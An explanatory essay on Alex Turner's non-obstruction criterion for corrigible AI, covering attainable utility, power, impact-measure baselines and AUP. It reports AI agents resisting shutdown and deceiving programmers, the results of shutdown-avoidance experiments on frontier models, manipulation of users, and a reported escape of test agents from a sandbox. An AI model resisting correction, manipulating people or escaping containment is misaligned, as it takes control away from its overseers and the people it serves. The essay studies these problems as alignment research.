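# Non-obstruction as a criterion for corrigible AI: the switched-off baseline, attainable utility and the goals of hypothetical people

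## What are corrigibility, attainable utility and impact?

An AI system meets the non-obstruction criterion if switching it on does not leave people less able to achieve any goal in a chosen set than they would have been with it off. Alex Turner, then a graduate student at Oregon State University, proposed the criterion in 2020. He meant it to explain why we want AI systems that we can correct, and he did not claim to know how to build one. The criterion draws on earlier work about machines that resist shutdown and on Turner's theory of why events matter to us.

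### Corrigibility and the fixed objective

An AI is corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down and does not manipulate them. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues introduced the notion to AI research in *Corrigibility* (2015). They pointed out that a programmer who finds a bug in ordinary software can stop the program and edit it. This becomes a problem with a system capable enough to choose its actions by their consequences, because being stopped can be one of those consequences.

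Suppose an agent always picks the action with the highest expected score under a fixed rule U, its utility function. The programmers meant to write a different rule, U\*, and now want to swap the two. The agent can evaluate the swap only by U. After the swap, a capable agent will be pursuing U\*, so the world will probably contain less of what U rewards, and preventing the swap scores better than allowing it. This is true even if the agent knows what the programmers intended, because U doesn't reward following their intentions. Deception can also score well, so the agent might behave as if it maximised U\* until it is too powerful to correct. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) makes the same point about training, where a partly learned goal can give an AI reason to avoid the updates that would finish teaching it the intended one.

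Shutdown is the crudest form of correction, and an obvious way to make an agent accept it is to reward the agent for shutting down when someone presses a button. Suppose the agent expects 10 points from carrying on with its task and 4 points from stopping after a press, and the chance of a press is one half. Its expected score is 7. If it can give up 1 point of its task score to talk the programmers out of pressing, so that the chance falls to one in ten, its expected score rises to 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 4 = 8.5. If the reward for stopping is 20 instead, leaving the button alone yields 15, but giving up 1 point of the task score to alarm the programmers, so that they press nine times in ten, yields 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 20 = 18.9. Soares and colleagues proved general versions of both failures. A reward of exactly 10 removes both incentives in this toy case, but they found no utility function that met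 all their demands, which included that any successor the agent builds should also obey the button.

They also doubted two quick fixes. One is to make the agent uncertain about its goal. An agent told to maximise people's internal satisfaction, whatever that turns out to be, would study whether opiates or stimulants work better, and it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people. The other is to add penalties for deception. The agent would then have reason to look for ways to mislead its programmers that the penalty's definition of deception doesn't cover.

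Their four requirements for a corrigible agent follow from these worries:

1. It tolerates, and preferably assists, the programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not attempt to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, when they break, or at least reports the breakage.
4. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or creates new systems.

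Turner's definition keeps the core of the first two. He thinks neither is much use alone. An AI that lets us correct it can still manipulate us into making the corrections it favours, and an AI that doesn't manipulate us may never let us correct it.

Researchers disagree about how strongly real systems will resist correction. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that an agent may have many goals, some of which, such as respect for human preferences, count against self-preservation. Staying switched on may therefore serve one goal without serving the agent's goals as a whole. He also finds the experimental evidence thin. In the most comprehensive test he discusses, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a list of maths problems and warned them partway through that the next request for a problem would trigger a shutdown script. The three most capable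 models, OpenAI's o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided the shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. An instruction to comply reduced the rate to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at DeepMind later found that telling three leading models how to shut themselves down eliminated the behaviour.

Thorstad is right that a maths quiz shows little about catastrophes, but much of the 2015 argument still holds despite his first objection. If an agent's resistance depends on what its goals contain and how it weighs them, it depends on what Soares and colleagues expected programmers to get wrong.

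### Correctable, beneficial, well-meaning

Turner separates corrigibility from impact alignment and intent alignment, though many writers call all three "alignment". An AI is *impact aligned* if the actual effects of deploying it are good by our goals. It is *intent aligned* if it honestly tries to work out what we want and bring it about. A doctor who prescribes the wrong drug in good faith is, on that occasion, intent aligned with the patient but not impact aligned.

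Corrigibility doesn't guarantee that an AI tries to help or that its effects are good. Turner's example is an AI that hurts one random person each day and otherwise does nothing. It is corrigible because it never hinders anyone who wants to modify it or switch it off, but it makes no effort to help and its effects are bad. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) contains a corresponding formal proposition that corrigibility and net human benefit are logically independent in general. An assistant can respond to every human intervention and still do harm on balance, or respond to none and still do good on balance.

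Presumably, we want corrigibility because people who can stop the daily injuries will stop them. That reason depends on what people can bring about, and Turner's other terms are a way of measuring this.

### Attainable utility and its landscape

A *payoff function* gives a number to each way the world could end up. Turner uses it to represent a goal formally and writes it P. For example, if a woman wants to get to the coast on Saturday, her payoff function might give 10 to arriving by noon, 4 to arriving by evening and 0 to not arriving.

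A *policy* is a plan that gives an action for every situation that may come up. For example, a policy might be to take the eight o'clock train, and to drive if the train does not run. Turner writes pol(P) for the policy that people would follow if their goal were P. This is what they would do, which need not be the best they could do. If the woman reliably sleeps through her alarm, pol(P) includes sleeping through it.

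*Attainable utility* (AU) is the payoff she can expect for a goal when she pursues it in her own way. If the train runs on four Saturdays in five and gets her to the coast by noon, and the car gets her there by evening, her AU for the coast is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 4 = 8.8.

The same calculation works for goals she does not have. She could build a shelf, visit her mother or practise the cello, and each of these has its own attainable utility given her skills, her money and the state of the roads. Her *AU landscape* is the attainable utilities of all these goals taken together. If her brother borrows the car, her attainable utility for the coast drops from 8.8 to 8, since she has lost her fallback. It drops much further for the shelf, because she cannot fetch the timber, and does not change for the cello. Losing the car affects different goals by different amounts, including goals she does not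 have.

A *spike* is a narrow group of goals with high attainable utility while most others have low attainable utility. If a developer buys up a village and turns it into a golf resort, residents who love golf can do more than before, but those who wanted to farm or keep a shop can do very little. Turner's standard example is the paperclip maximiser, a hypothetical AI that turns everything within reach into paperclips. People who wanted paperclips would do very well, but human attainable utility for nearly every other goal would fall to almost nothing. The sharpness of the spike also depends on human ability. If people were clever enough to outmanoeuvre the AI, switching it on would barely change their attainable utility across goals.

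Whether attainable utility rises or falls depends on the *baseline*, the situation with which we compare the AI's effect. When a bus comes ten minutes late, its passengers arrive ten minutes later than scheduled, but they may still arrive half an hour earlier than if they had walked. The baseline for non-obstruction is the world in which people never activate the AI.

### Impact and power

Turner developed this vocabulary in a series of posts under his online name, before he applied it to corrigibility. In *Reframing Impact*, TurnTrout (2019) asked why some things seem like really big deals, and answered that an event matters to us only if it changes our ability to get what we want.

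In *Deducing Impact*, Turner (2019) observes that a traffic jam is bad for late commuters but matters little to anyone else. If the sun exploded, almost any creature on Earth would lose almost everything it could have done, whatever its goals, but a distant alien could be unaffected. The sun's survival has no impact on us because we already expect it, but if we had all grown up expecting the explosion, the news that it wasn't coming would have an enormous impact.

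Turner argues that impact is a change in attainable utility, not the amount of physical change in the world. Rearranging a great many stars that we will never reach would be an immense physical change, but it would make no difference to us. He also argues that a cash bonus would feel just as welcome to a person who had no idea what matter is made of. These examples appeal to intuition, and Turner has no survey or experiment to support them. I think they are enough to show that counting physical changes is the wrong measure. They are less convincing as proof that attainable utility fully explains impact, since some events change what a person wants, and the theory then needs a rule for whether to measure impact by the old goal or the new one.

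Some losses matter to one kind of agent and some to nearly everyone. Losing a family photograph damages few goals. Losing money, health or freedom of movement damages most of them, and here Turner's notion of power comes in: power is the average ability to achieve goals drawn from some distribution. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, gave a version for an agent that always acts optimally:

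$$\mathrm{POWER}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R}\big[V^{*}_{R}(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big]$$

Here s is the agent's current state, R is a reward function drawn at random from the distribution, and V\* is the largest total reward the agent can expect from s onwards. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent cannot change the state it is already in, and the fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

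For example, suppose each state has a reward drawn at random between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in a dead end has a POWER of 1/2, the average of a single draw. An agent that can either stay where it is or move to one other place and stay there has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws. The difference of 1/6 is the value of having a choice. But these figures depend on the distribution of goals. Turner and colleagues point out that if the only goal in the distribution is to stay in the dead end, the dead end has the highest POWER.

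Turner also uses power to explain spikes. An AI with a slightly wrong goal would be expected to produce slightly bad results, but he said in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021) that this alone had never explained to him why the results should be so bad that everybody dies. His answer is that most goals are easier to achieve with more control over the world, and people may lose the control that the AI gains. The mathematical results behind this are limited to perfectly optimal agents that can observe everything, and Turner told AXRP that the paper by itself should not greatly change anyone's view of real-world risk. Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, raises five challenges to theorems of this kind, including Turner's. The definition of power does not depend on the theorems, so it can be used to compare how much people could do before and after an event without any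 view on what optimal machines tend to seek.

### Why protect goals we do not have?

Even if engineers could align an AI perfectly with any payoff function they typed in, they would still need a function to type, and nobody can write down everything people want. An AI that skilfully pursued a slightly wrong function would achieve a high payoff for the wrong goal. Turner proposes hedging. If we cannot specify our true goal, we can ask for an AI that leaves us able to pursue any of a large set of goals, and hope that the set includes the true one.

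One AI with one policy can serve many goals at once, even if nobody has told it which goal is the real one, because people's own actions depend on what they want. If the AI leaves them enough control over what happens, someone who wants green cars will paint cars green and someone who wants cake will eat cake, and the AI need not work out which person it is dealing with. The power to correct or stop the AI is one way of keeping that control, which is why Turner regards corrigibility as a means to something else.

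The hedge works best when the abilities to achieve different goals increase or decrease together. As Turner said on AXRP, if you die, you cannot do either of two things you might have wanted to do. The hedge works less well when goals compete for the same resource. If an AI helps preserve a wood as a home for owls, it takes timber away from someone who wanted planks. The hedge also cannot protect a goal that its designers forgot to include in the set.

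The claim that an AI leaves people no worse off in their ability to get what they want therefore leaves three questions open. The first is which world to compare against, since a world without this AI may have troubles, or other AIs, of its own. The second is which goals to count, since some conflict and some are vile. The third is whether to assume that people pursue their goals as they do now, making mistakes and changing their minds, or that they never make a mistake.

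## What exactly does non-obstruction require?

Turner states the criterion for a game with two players, a human and an AI. The human moves first and either switches the AI on or leaves it off. The game then continues until it reaches one of its end states, and a goal gives each end state a number. An AI is non-obstructive with respect to a set of goals S if

$$\forall P\in S:\quad V_P^{\mathrm{pol}(P)}(\text{on}\mid\pi^{AI})\;\ge\;V_P^{\mathrm{pol}(P)}(\text{off}\mid\pi^{AI})$$

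Whichever goal in S people have, they can expect their own efforts to produce at least as good a result with the AI on as with it off.

P is a goal from the set, and ∀P∈S means that the condition must hold for every such goal separately. V is attainable utility. Its subscript shows which goal the scores are based on, and its superscript shows which plan people follow. "On" and "off" are the two situations right after the human's first move. π^AI is the AI's policy, which makes no difference on the right-hand side because an AI that nobody switches on does nothing. The AI only has to behave in some way and need not have a goal of its own.

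The same P appears on both sides, so an AI cannot pass by changing what people want. If it persuades a keen violinist to prefer television, V still depends on her original goal, so the concerts she never gives lower it. The AI also cannot pass by doing well on average, because a gain for one goal never makes up for a loss on another.

*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) restates the definition for an AI that can receive a shutdown request. It lists several utility functions that the human might have and pairs each with a change in the human's behaviour. For example, someone who comes to like a chatbot may stop asking it to shut down. The AI is non-obstructive if, for every pair on the list, the human can expect to do at least as well as if the AI had shut down. These pairs correspond to Turner's pol. The paper also offers a simple test of control, by which a person is in control if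 the AI would still obey them if they changed their mind. This idea is looser than the two formulas, which compare payoffs and don't mention obedience.

### Pancakes, donuts and dogs

Turner's example is a small game. If the human leaves the AI off, the human chooses between a future with donuts and a future with dogs. If the human switches it on, the human has no further say, and the AI chooses between those two futures and a third with pancakes, which people cannot make without the AI.

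Suppose pancakes are worth 10, donuts 5 and dogs 0 under goal 1, while pancakes are worth 2, donuts 0 and dogs 10 under goal 2. With the AI off, someone with goal 1 picks donuts and gets 5, and someone with goal 2 picks dogs and gets 10. If the AI is on and its policy is to pick pancakes, the value for goal 1 rises from 5 to 10, but the value for goal 2 falls from 10 to 2. Turner calls the "on" value minus the "off" value the AI's impact on a goal, so the impacts here are +5 and −8.

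The AI cannot fix this by picking something else. The last row of the table shows a changed game, in which the AI adds pancakes to the human's menu and lets the human choose.

| What happens after activation | Impact on goal 1 | Impact on goal 2 | Non-obstructive for both goals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI picks pancakes | 10 − 5 = +5 | 2 − 10 = −8 | No |
| The AI picks donuts | 5 − 5 = 0 | 0 − 10 = −10 | No |
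| The AI picks dogs | 0 − 5 = −5 | 10 − 10 = 0 | No |
| The human picks from all three | 10 − 5 = +5 | 10 − 10 = 0 | Yes |

Turner concedes that his game is unfair to the AI, because every move it can make obstructs someone. The longer menu of options removes this unfairness, as long as people can still find what they want on it.

Non-obstruction also differs from power, which Turner defines as average ability across goals. If goal 1 has a probability of 0.9 and goal 2 a probability of 0.1, an AI that picks pancakes raises people's power by 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 8 = 3.7, but it is still obstructive. A non-obstructive AI, however, cannot reduce power, whatever probabilities we give to the goals in S, because none of those goals loses anything.

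### The margin, the year and the later moves

Taken strictly, the inequality would condemn almost every machine. Switching on a computer uses a few pence of electricity, so it obstructs anyone whose only goal is to have as much money as possible. Turner therefore allows a small margin ε, and the condition becomes

$$V_P^{\mathrm{pol}(P)}(\text{on}\mid\pi^{AI})\;\ge\;V_P^{\mathrm{pol}(P)}(\text{off}\mid\pi^{AI})-\varepsilon$$

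He wants the margin only to rule out trivial counterexamples and doesn't say how large it should be, though a critic has suggested that a generous one might also allow some useful delays.

A margin makes the result depend on the units in which we score a goal, which Turner doesn't discuss. Without a margin, if we multiply all of goal 2's payoffs by a thousand, an impact of −8 becomes −8,000, and the AI fails either way. With a margin of 1, a loss of 0.8 passes, but the same loss written as 800 fails. Anyone who uses a margin must first put the goals on a common scale, for example by giving the worst end state 0 and the best end state 1. Small losses can also add up. If people switch on fifty AIs in turn and each lowers the score for the same goal by 0.1, every AI passes with a margin of 0.1, but people end up 5 points worse off.

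Turner also suggests measuring attainable utility over only a year or so, because people may then deploy another powerful AI and change the world so much that we can no longer learn anything about this one from the comparison. But with that limit, an AI that is useful for its first year and seizes control in the fourteenth month would pass when tested on the day of activation.

Partly for this reason, a single check at the start is too weak. Turner says that, strictly, the condition should hold throughout the part of the game that follows activation. A check three months in covers the next twelve months, which include the seizure of control, so the policy fails. Later checks also catch bad outcomes that are averaged out in an expected value. Suppose activation has an even chance of raising a goal by 6 points or permanently lowering it by 4. The expected impact is +1, so the policy passes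 at the start, but half the time people end up 4 points down and a later check fails.

Turner leaves open what we should compare with at these later points. Carey and Everitt's version suggests one answer. They treat each moment in a long interaction as its own shutdown problem and ask whether people would do better if the AI stopped now. Suppose an AI has taken over a city's electricity supply and the city has scrapped its old controls. Compared with a world that never had the AI, carrying on leaves people 10 points worse off, and stopping would black out the city and leave them 20 points worse off. Carrying on is better than stopping, so this AI passes Carey and Everitt's test. They recognise that an AI can satisfy their definition of non-obstruction by making itself indispensable, so they add a separate requirement, *caution*, under which people must always be able to shut the AI down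 without loss. Turner's comparison with a world that never had the AI rules this AI out without a separate requirement, because it leaves people 10 points worse off. The stricter condition works best if it keeps that comparison at every later point.

### Grades of impact alignment

Turner turns impact alignment into a scale, on which an AI is

- *maximally impact aligned* with a goal if no other policy it could follow would give the goal a higher "on" value;
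- *impact aligned* if its impact on the goal is positive;
- *non-obstructive* if its impact is positive or zero;
- *impact unaligned* if its impact is negative;
- *maximally impact unaligned* if no other policy would give the goal a lower "on" value.

Non-obstruction is therefore a weak form of impact alignment that differs from the ordinary form only in allowing zero impact. An unused calculator, for example, is non-obstructive for nearly every goal. The requirement becomes demanding only when S, the set of goals, is large, because the AI must then avoid harming people with very different aims.

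The AI that picks pancakes is maximally impact aligned with goal 1, because 10 is the most that anyone with goal 1 can get, but it is impact unaligned with goal 2. Turner gives a larger example, an AI dictator that is perfectly aligned with the values people had when they built it. It would obstruct most other goals, including those the same people might later hold.

The top and bottom grades, maximally aligned and maximally unaligned, can give odd results because they compare the AI's policies with one another and not with the "off" world. One example is the goal that nobody ever activates an AI, with a payoff of 10 if people leave it off and 0 otherwise. Every policy gives 0 once the AI is on, so every AI is both maximally aligned and maximally unaligned with this goal, and every AI obstructs it. Turner sets goals like this aside as silly. That is reasonable for his purposes, but somebody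 must then decide which goals are silly before applying the test.

### How one policy can serve many goals

π^AI cannot depend directly on P, but pol(P) does, and this is how one AI policy can serve people with different goals. Turner expresses the link between goals and outcomes with *mutual information*, a measure of how much one fact tells us about another. Suppose goals 1 and 2 are equally likely. With the AI off, an observer who sees donuts at the end of the game knows that the human had goal 1, and an observer who sees dogs knows that it was goal 2. The outcome carries one bit of information about the goal, enough to answer one yes-or-no question. If the AI always picks pancakes, the outcome carries none, and everything depends on whether the programmers guessed the goal correctly. The longer menu restores the bit.

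An outcome that reveals people's goals is not enough for non-obstruction. An AI could watch what people reach for, then serve dogs to everyone with goal 1 and pancakes to everyone with goal 2. The outcome would still reveal the goal perfectly, but the payoffs would be 0 and 2. Nor does the outcome always need to reveal the goal. If pancakes also had a payoff of 10 under goal 2, the AI could serve them to everybody and obstruct nobody. People need their choices to affect the result in the direction they intend, at least where their goals favor different outcomes.

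In principle, an AI could do far more than stay out of the way. Turner imagines a game in which the human announces a goal each turn and the AI takes the best action for that goal. This is a single policy, but it can be maximally aligned with a vast number of goals. He expects real systems to face a tradeoff between how strongly they help and how many goals they avoid obstructing. A much simpler AI could give people a large sum of money and shut itself off. That could help both someone who wants more blue walls and someone who wants fewer, as long as they spend the money sensibly.

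Turner thinks people are much more likely to act correctly on their own goals than to build an AI that does it for them, because information about what they want is private to them. This is his main reason for expecting control to be safer than a better guess at human values.

### Manipulation as obstruction

The policy pol(P) covers every situation, including what people do when someone gives them advice. It therefore already reflects how easily they can be led, so manipulation can lower attainable utility just as other actions can.

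In Turner's example, a person asks an AI for help choosing shoes. If this person ends up with blue shoes whatever they wanted at the start, the AI has probably manipulated them, because a non-manipulative AI would let what they wanted determine what they bought. Suppose three shoppers want blue, red and brown shoes, and each values the colour they want at 10 and any other colour at 3. All three would get 10 without the AI, but with it they all buy blue, so the first shopper still gets 10 and the other two get 3. The AI obstructs two of the three goals, even though each shopper made the purchase freely.

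Carey and Everitt describe an AI that serves the actual user well and still obstructs. Their chatbot first manipulates its user, then does the opposite of what the user tells it. Because it has worked out what the user values, the manipulation and the disobedience cancel out, and it shuts down when it should. But if the user had simply wanted the chatbot to obey, they would get −1, compared with 0 if it had shut down. Checking only the outcome for the actual user would miss this problem.

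With this approach, Turner doesn't have to define manipulation, which he suspects is the wrong thing to try to define directly. Its weakness is that it allows manipulation that makes nobody worse off. For example, an AI might lie to the three shoppers about the stock and still leave each with the right colour. The AI would break Soares and colleagues' rule against attempting to deceive people, but it would be non-obstructive unless S included the goal of not being lied to.

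### Which systems pass?

We can show the criterion on a graph of the AU landscape, with one curve for the AI on and another for the AI off. The AI passes if the "on" curve is at or above the "off" curve for every goal in S. The paperclip maximiser fails for almost every goal except making paperclips. Turner also describes an AI that is very good at helping people paint things blue, helps modestly with most other goals and prevents torture. It passes if S leaves out torture and fails if S includes it, so the result depends on who chooses S.

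A harder case for anyone who cares about corrigibility is an AI that does not let us modify it but greatly increases our abilities and then leaves our future to us. It easily satisfies non-obstruction. It is incorrigible by Turner's own definition, but he thinks it would be odd to use such a damning word for it. To him, this suggests that we want corrigibility for the sake of something else. He would still prefer an AI that people can modify, because it would be hard to know in advance that this one would turn out so well. The example shows only that a harmless incorrigible AI is conceivable, which is not enough for people deciding whether to switch one on.

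In 2020 Turner also classed that year's AI systems, along with calculators, as non-obstructive for three sample goals: painting cars green, hoarding pebbles and eating cake. Turner added that an AI well below human ability is obstructive if it gradually reduces people's control over the future. In July 2026, according to the *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

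### Outcomes, not intentions

Suppose an AI sincerely wants to help, but switching it on starts a chain of accidents that detonates a nuclear bomb. Turner accepts that this AI is obstructive, since people can do much less after the explosion than they could have done if the AI had stayed off. By the same reasoning, an AI that kills everyone could count as non-obstructive if another AI would soon have killed them anyway. An AI could also resent working for us and still be non-obstructive, as long as we lost nothing by switching it on.

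V is an expected value, but Turner says he means what would actually happen if we deployed the AI. If activating the AI would in fact set off a bomb, that bomb counts in full, even if the best engineers would have put the chance at one in a billion. Developers can therefore hope for non-obstruction, and perhaps find evidence of it, but they cannot establish it just by inspecting a design.

One advantage of leaving intentions out is that the test applies equally to software that has none, and Turner notes that one could also apply it to hiring a new employee. Carey and Everitt defend their own behavioural definition of control on similar grounds. Soares and colleagues define corrigibility partly by what an agent attempts, so formalising their definition directly would probably require a theory of intent. A behavioural definition is easier to test because the tester doesn't need access to the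 AI's internals or assumptions about how it works. This advantage is smaller than it sounds for non-obstruction, because a tester can observe what an AI does but not what would have happened to people with other goals if the AI had stayed off.

Turner also names a version based on intent, in which the AI *tries* not to reduce people's attainable utility. The well-meaning AI that sets off the bomb would satisfy this version, and the resentful helper might not. Turner thinks people may have to fall back on the intent version, because the outcome version assumes that a human has a definite payoff function. He calls that assumption unrealistic and says the outcome version may not make sense without it.

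### A tool of analysis or a rule for machines?

Turner offers the inequality as a way to think about what makes an AI safe to switch on. He does not propose that an AI should check it before acting. To do so, the AI would need to know what people would do under every goal in S, with and without the AI, and he says outright that we cannot work out pol. When a critic treated the inequality as a plan for building safe AI, Turner compared it to Kepler's laws, which describe how the planets move but are not a way of getting to the moon. The critic replied that it must still be a constraint of some kind, because some behaviour satisfies it and some does not.

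Turner's limit does protect him from several complaints. A definition can be sound even if nobody can calculate the answer in practice. He also doesn't need to worry about an AI that looks for loopholes, which would be a serious fault in a training method, because he isn't offering one. For example, if engineers trained an AI to satisfy the inequality, and its model of people assumed that they always plan well, the AI could leave people in a world where any slip would be fatal and still score well by its own calculation.

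The limit doesn't protect his account against wrong verdicts. He claims that people who ask for corrigibility across a wide set of goals actually want non-obstruction across that set. An AI that everyone would want on reflection but that fails the test would count against this claim, as would one that nobody would want but that passes, whether or not any machine ever uses the formula. The comparison with Kepler supports the critic here, because a planet that strayed from its ellipse would count against Kepler's laws even though they don't explain how to build a rocket.

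It is also easy to go from using the definition as a tool to using it as a rule. Turner asks whether someone could prove, under cautious assumptions about how clever people are, that a given AI is very likely to be non-obstructive. An engineer with such a proof would be using the definition as a specification. Other researchers have built related ideas into an AI's objective. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, one of the five parts of the agent's objective extends Attainable Utility Preservation, an earlier method of Turner's that penalises an agent for changing how much it can achieve. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) goes further and gives the AI the objective of increasing human power, though "softly", so that it favours high-scoring actions without always choosing the highest-scoring one. To plan this way, the AI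 needs a model of how imperfectly rational people would pursue many different goals. Such a model is an estimate of the function that Turner said we cannot work out, and any mistake in it affects what the AI does to people.

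## How do impact measures choose the world they compare with?

Turner can describe the switched-off world loosely because he doesn't expect anyone to compute it, but researchers who work on side effects have to compute something like it. A side effect is a change that an agent makes while pursuing its goal and that nobody asked for. For example, a robot might break a vase because its designers told it only to cross the room. The usual remedy is an *impact measure*, a penalty that the designers subtract from the agent's reward. The code that calculates this penalty needs an exact description of the world to compare with.

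At DeepMind, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, split the penalty into a baseline state s′ and a measure d of how far the actual state s is from it. At each step t the agent takes an action a and receives

$$r(s_t,a_t)-\beta\, d(s_{t+1};s'_{t+1})$$

where r is the reward for the task and β sets how much the penalty counts. With a suitable β, a robot cook still breaks eggs for an omelette, because the reward is large and there is no other way to earn it. It walks around a vase, because the detour costs less than the penalty.

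### Three baselines

The *starting-state baseline* is the world as it was when the agent began. This works if only the agent changes the world. To show what happens otherwise, Krakovna and colleagues simulated a sushi restaurant in which a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry customer. The agent earns its reward by reaching a certain square, which takes the same number of steps whether or not it touches the dish. Once the customer eats the sushi, the world cannot return to its starting state, so the agent has a reason to take the dish off the belt. This fault, in which the agent stops changes that people or natural processes would have made, is called *interference*.

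The *inaction baseline* is the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing since the start. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent is not penalized for letting it happen. In one version of this baseline, which Krakovna and colleagues trace to earlier work by Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein, the agent was never switched on. In the other version, the agent is running but always chooses a null action, or "noop". Krakovna and colleagues use the noop in their experiments and assume that it has the same effect as being off for that step.

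Outside a simulation, the two versions can differ. Suppose a hospital installs a monitoring system, and the night nurse checks on patients less often because she trusts it. If the system then stays silent all night, it has done nothing wrong by the noop version, but the patients are worse off than if the hospital had never switched it on. Turner's "off" means the system was never switched on, so by his criterion the silent system obstructs the patients.

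The inaction baseline has a different fault, called *offsetting*. In another of the small test worlds, a belt carries a vase towards a drop, and the agent earns a reward for taking the vase off. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase counts as a departure from the baseline, and the agent is penalized for it at every later step. The agent does best by collecting the reward and then putting the vase back on the belt.

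The *stepwise inaction baseline* is the world as it would be if the agent had done nothing at the latest step but had acted as it did before then. The agent is penalized for the rescue once, when it earns the reward, and gains nothing by undoing it. In its simplest form, however, this baseline misses delayed effects. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still whole one step later. When the vase hits the ground, it would have broken even if the agent had done nothing at that step.

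The standard fix is an *inaction rollout*, in which the designers simulate both worlds forward, with the agent doing nothing in either, and compare what happens later. The vase breaks in only one of them, so the agent is penalized when it lets go.

Krakovna and colleagues use the example of a driver on a winding road to show a remaining problem with comparing each action to doing nothing at that moment. Doing nothing would crash the car. The agent therefore gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, which would have been wrecked anyway. It may also get a large penalty for each turn of the wheel that keeps the car on the road, because each turn prevents a crash. A better default would be to follow the road, but such a default is hard to define without already knowing the task. The never-switched-on baseline avoids this problem, because in that case the car never leaves the garage.

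### Measuring the distance

The simplest measure of distance is *unreachability*, which is how hard it is to get back to the baseline state. It reaches its maximum after any irreversible act, so an agent that has broken one vase pays nothing extra for breaking ninety-nine more. *Relative reachability* counts how many states the agent can no longer reach:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\max\{0,\;R(s';x)-R(s;x)\}$$

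Here s is the actual state, s′ is the baseline state, x runs through all N possible states, and R(s;x) measures how easily the agent can get from s to x. In the undiscounted version, R is the probability that the agent ever reaches x if it tries its best. In the discounted version, R is also lower when x takes longer to reach.

For example, a room with two vases has four states, since each vase is either whole or broken. If both are whole, the agent can reach all four states. After it breaks one vase, it can reach two states, and the penalty is 2/4. After it breaks both, it can reach only one state, and the penalty is 3/4. Unreachability gives a penalty of 1 in both cases.

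Krakovna and colleagues tested the three baselines with unreachability, relative reachability and a version of attainable utility. Their agents learned by trial and error over 10,000 episodes, and the results are averages over 20 runs. On their scale, 0 is the unsafe behaviour and 1 is the best possible performance.

In the sushi restaurant, an agent with no penalty scored 0.8. Adding a relative reachability or attainable utility penalty with the starting-state baseline lowered the score to 0, so the penalty caused the harm. With either inaction baseline, agents scored close to 1 under every penalty. In the vase world, an agent with no penalty scored 0.98, but one with discounted relative reachability and the inaction baseline scored 0 because it put the vase back. Agents did well under every penalty with the stepwise baseline. A third world tested whether agents would push a box into a corner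 from which they couldn't retrieve it. Agents with the unreachability penalty scored 0 with all three baselines, while those with the other two penalties scored close to 1.

Each of these worlds isolates one fault, so the results are good evidence that the faults are real. They are weaker evidence that a designer could avoid the faults. For each penalty, the researchers tried eight values of β between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one that scored best on their true objective, which the agent couldn't see. A designer who could score agents on that objective would have little need for an impact measure.

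### Attainable utility preservation

Attainable Utility Preservation (AUP) replaces states with goals. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, gave the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions R₁, R₂ and so on, besides its task reward R. The penalty for taking action a in state s is

$$\text{PENALTY}(s,a)=\sum_i\big|Q_{R_i}(s,a)-Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)\big|$$

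Q is the most reward of type i that the agent could expect if it took the action now and then did its best to pursue Rᵢ. The symbol ∅ stands for doing nothing, so this is a stepwise baseline. The agent then maximises

$$R(s,a)-\lambda\times\frac{\text{penalty}}{\text{scale}}$$

where the scale is the total of the auxiliary values after doing nothing, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose two auxiliary goals are each worth 10 if the agent does nothing. Pushing a crate into a corner lowers one of them to 4, so the penalty is 6 and the scale is 20. With λ at 0.67, as in the main experiments, the push reduces the agent's reward by 0.67 × 6/20, or about 0.2. A gentler push that lowers one goal to 9 reduces it by about 0.03. Reaching the target is worth 1, so the agent has good reason to take a slightly longer route and push gently.

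The auxiliary rewards were random, and none described a side effect. The default number was thirty, but five were enough for good behaviour. Turner and colleagues argue from this that the values of different goals tend to rise and fall together. Turner's hedging argument for non-obstruction also requires this.

"Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation" tests AUP in five small worlds. The agent had to avoid pushing a crate into a corner (Options), bumping into a person (Damage), disabling its off-switch (Correction), putting a rescued vase back on a conveyor belt (Offset) and blocking a pallet on its way to someone (Interference). The paper also tests variants of AUP with one design choice changed.

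| Agent | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUP | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| AUP, inaction baseline | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| AUP, penalising losses only | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, learned without a world model | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
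| Relative reachability | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |

AUP penalises gains as well as losses in an agent's ability to achieve goals, so that it discourages the agent from escaping shutdown. An agent that escapes can do more for nearly every goal than one that is shut down, so AUP would not penalise escaping if it counted only losses.

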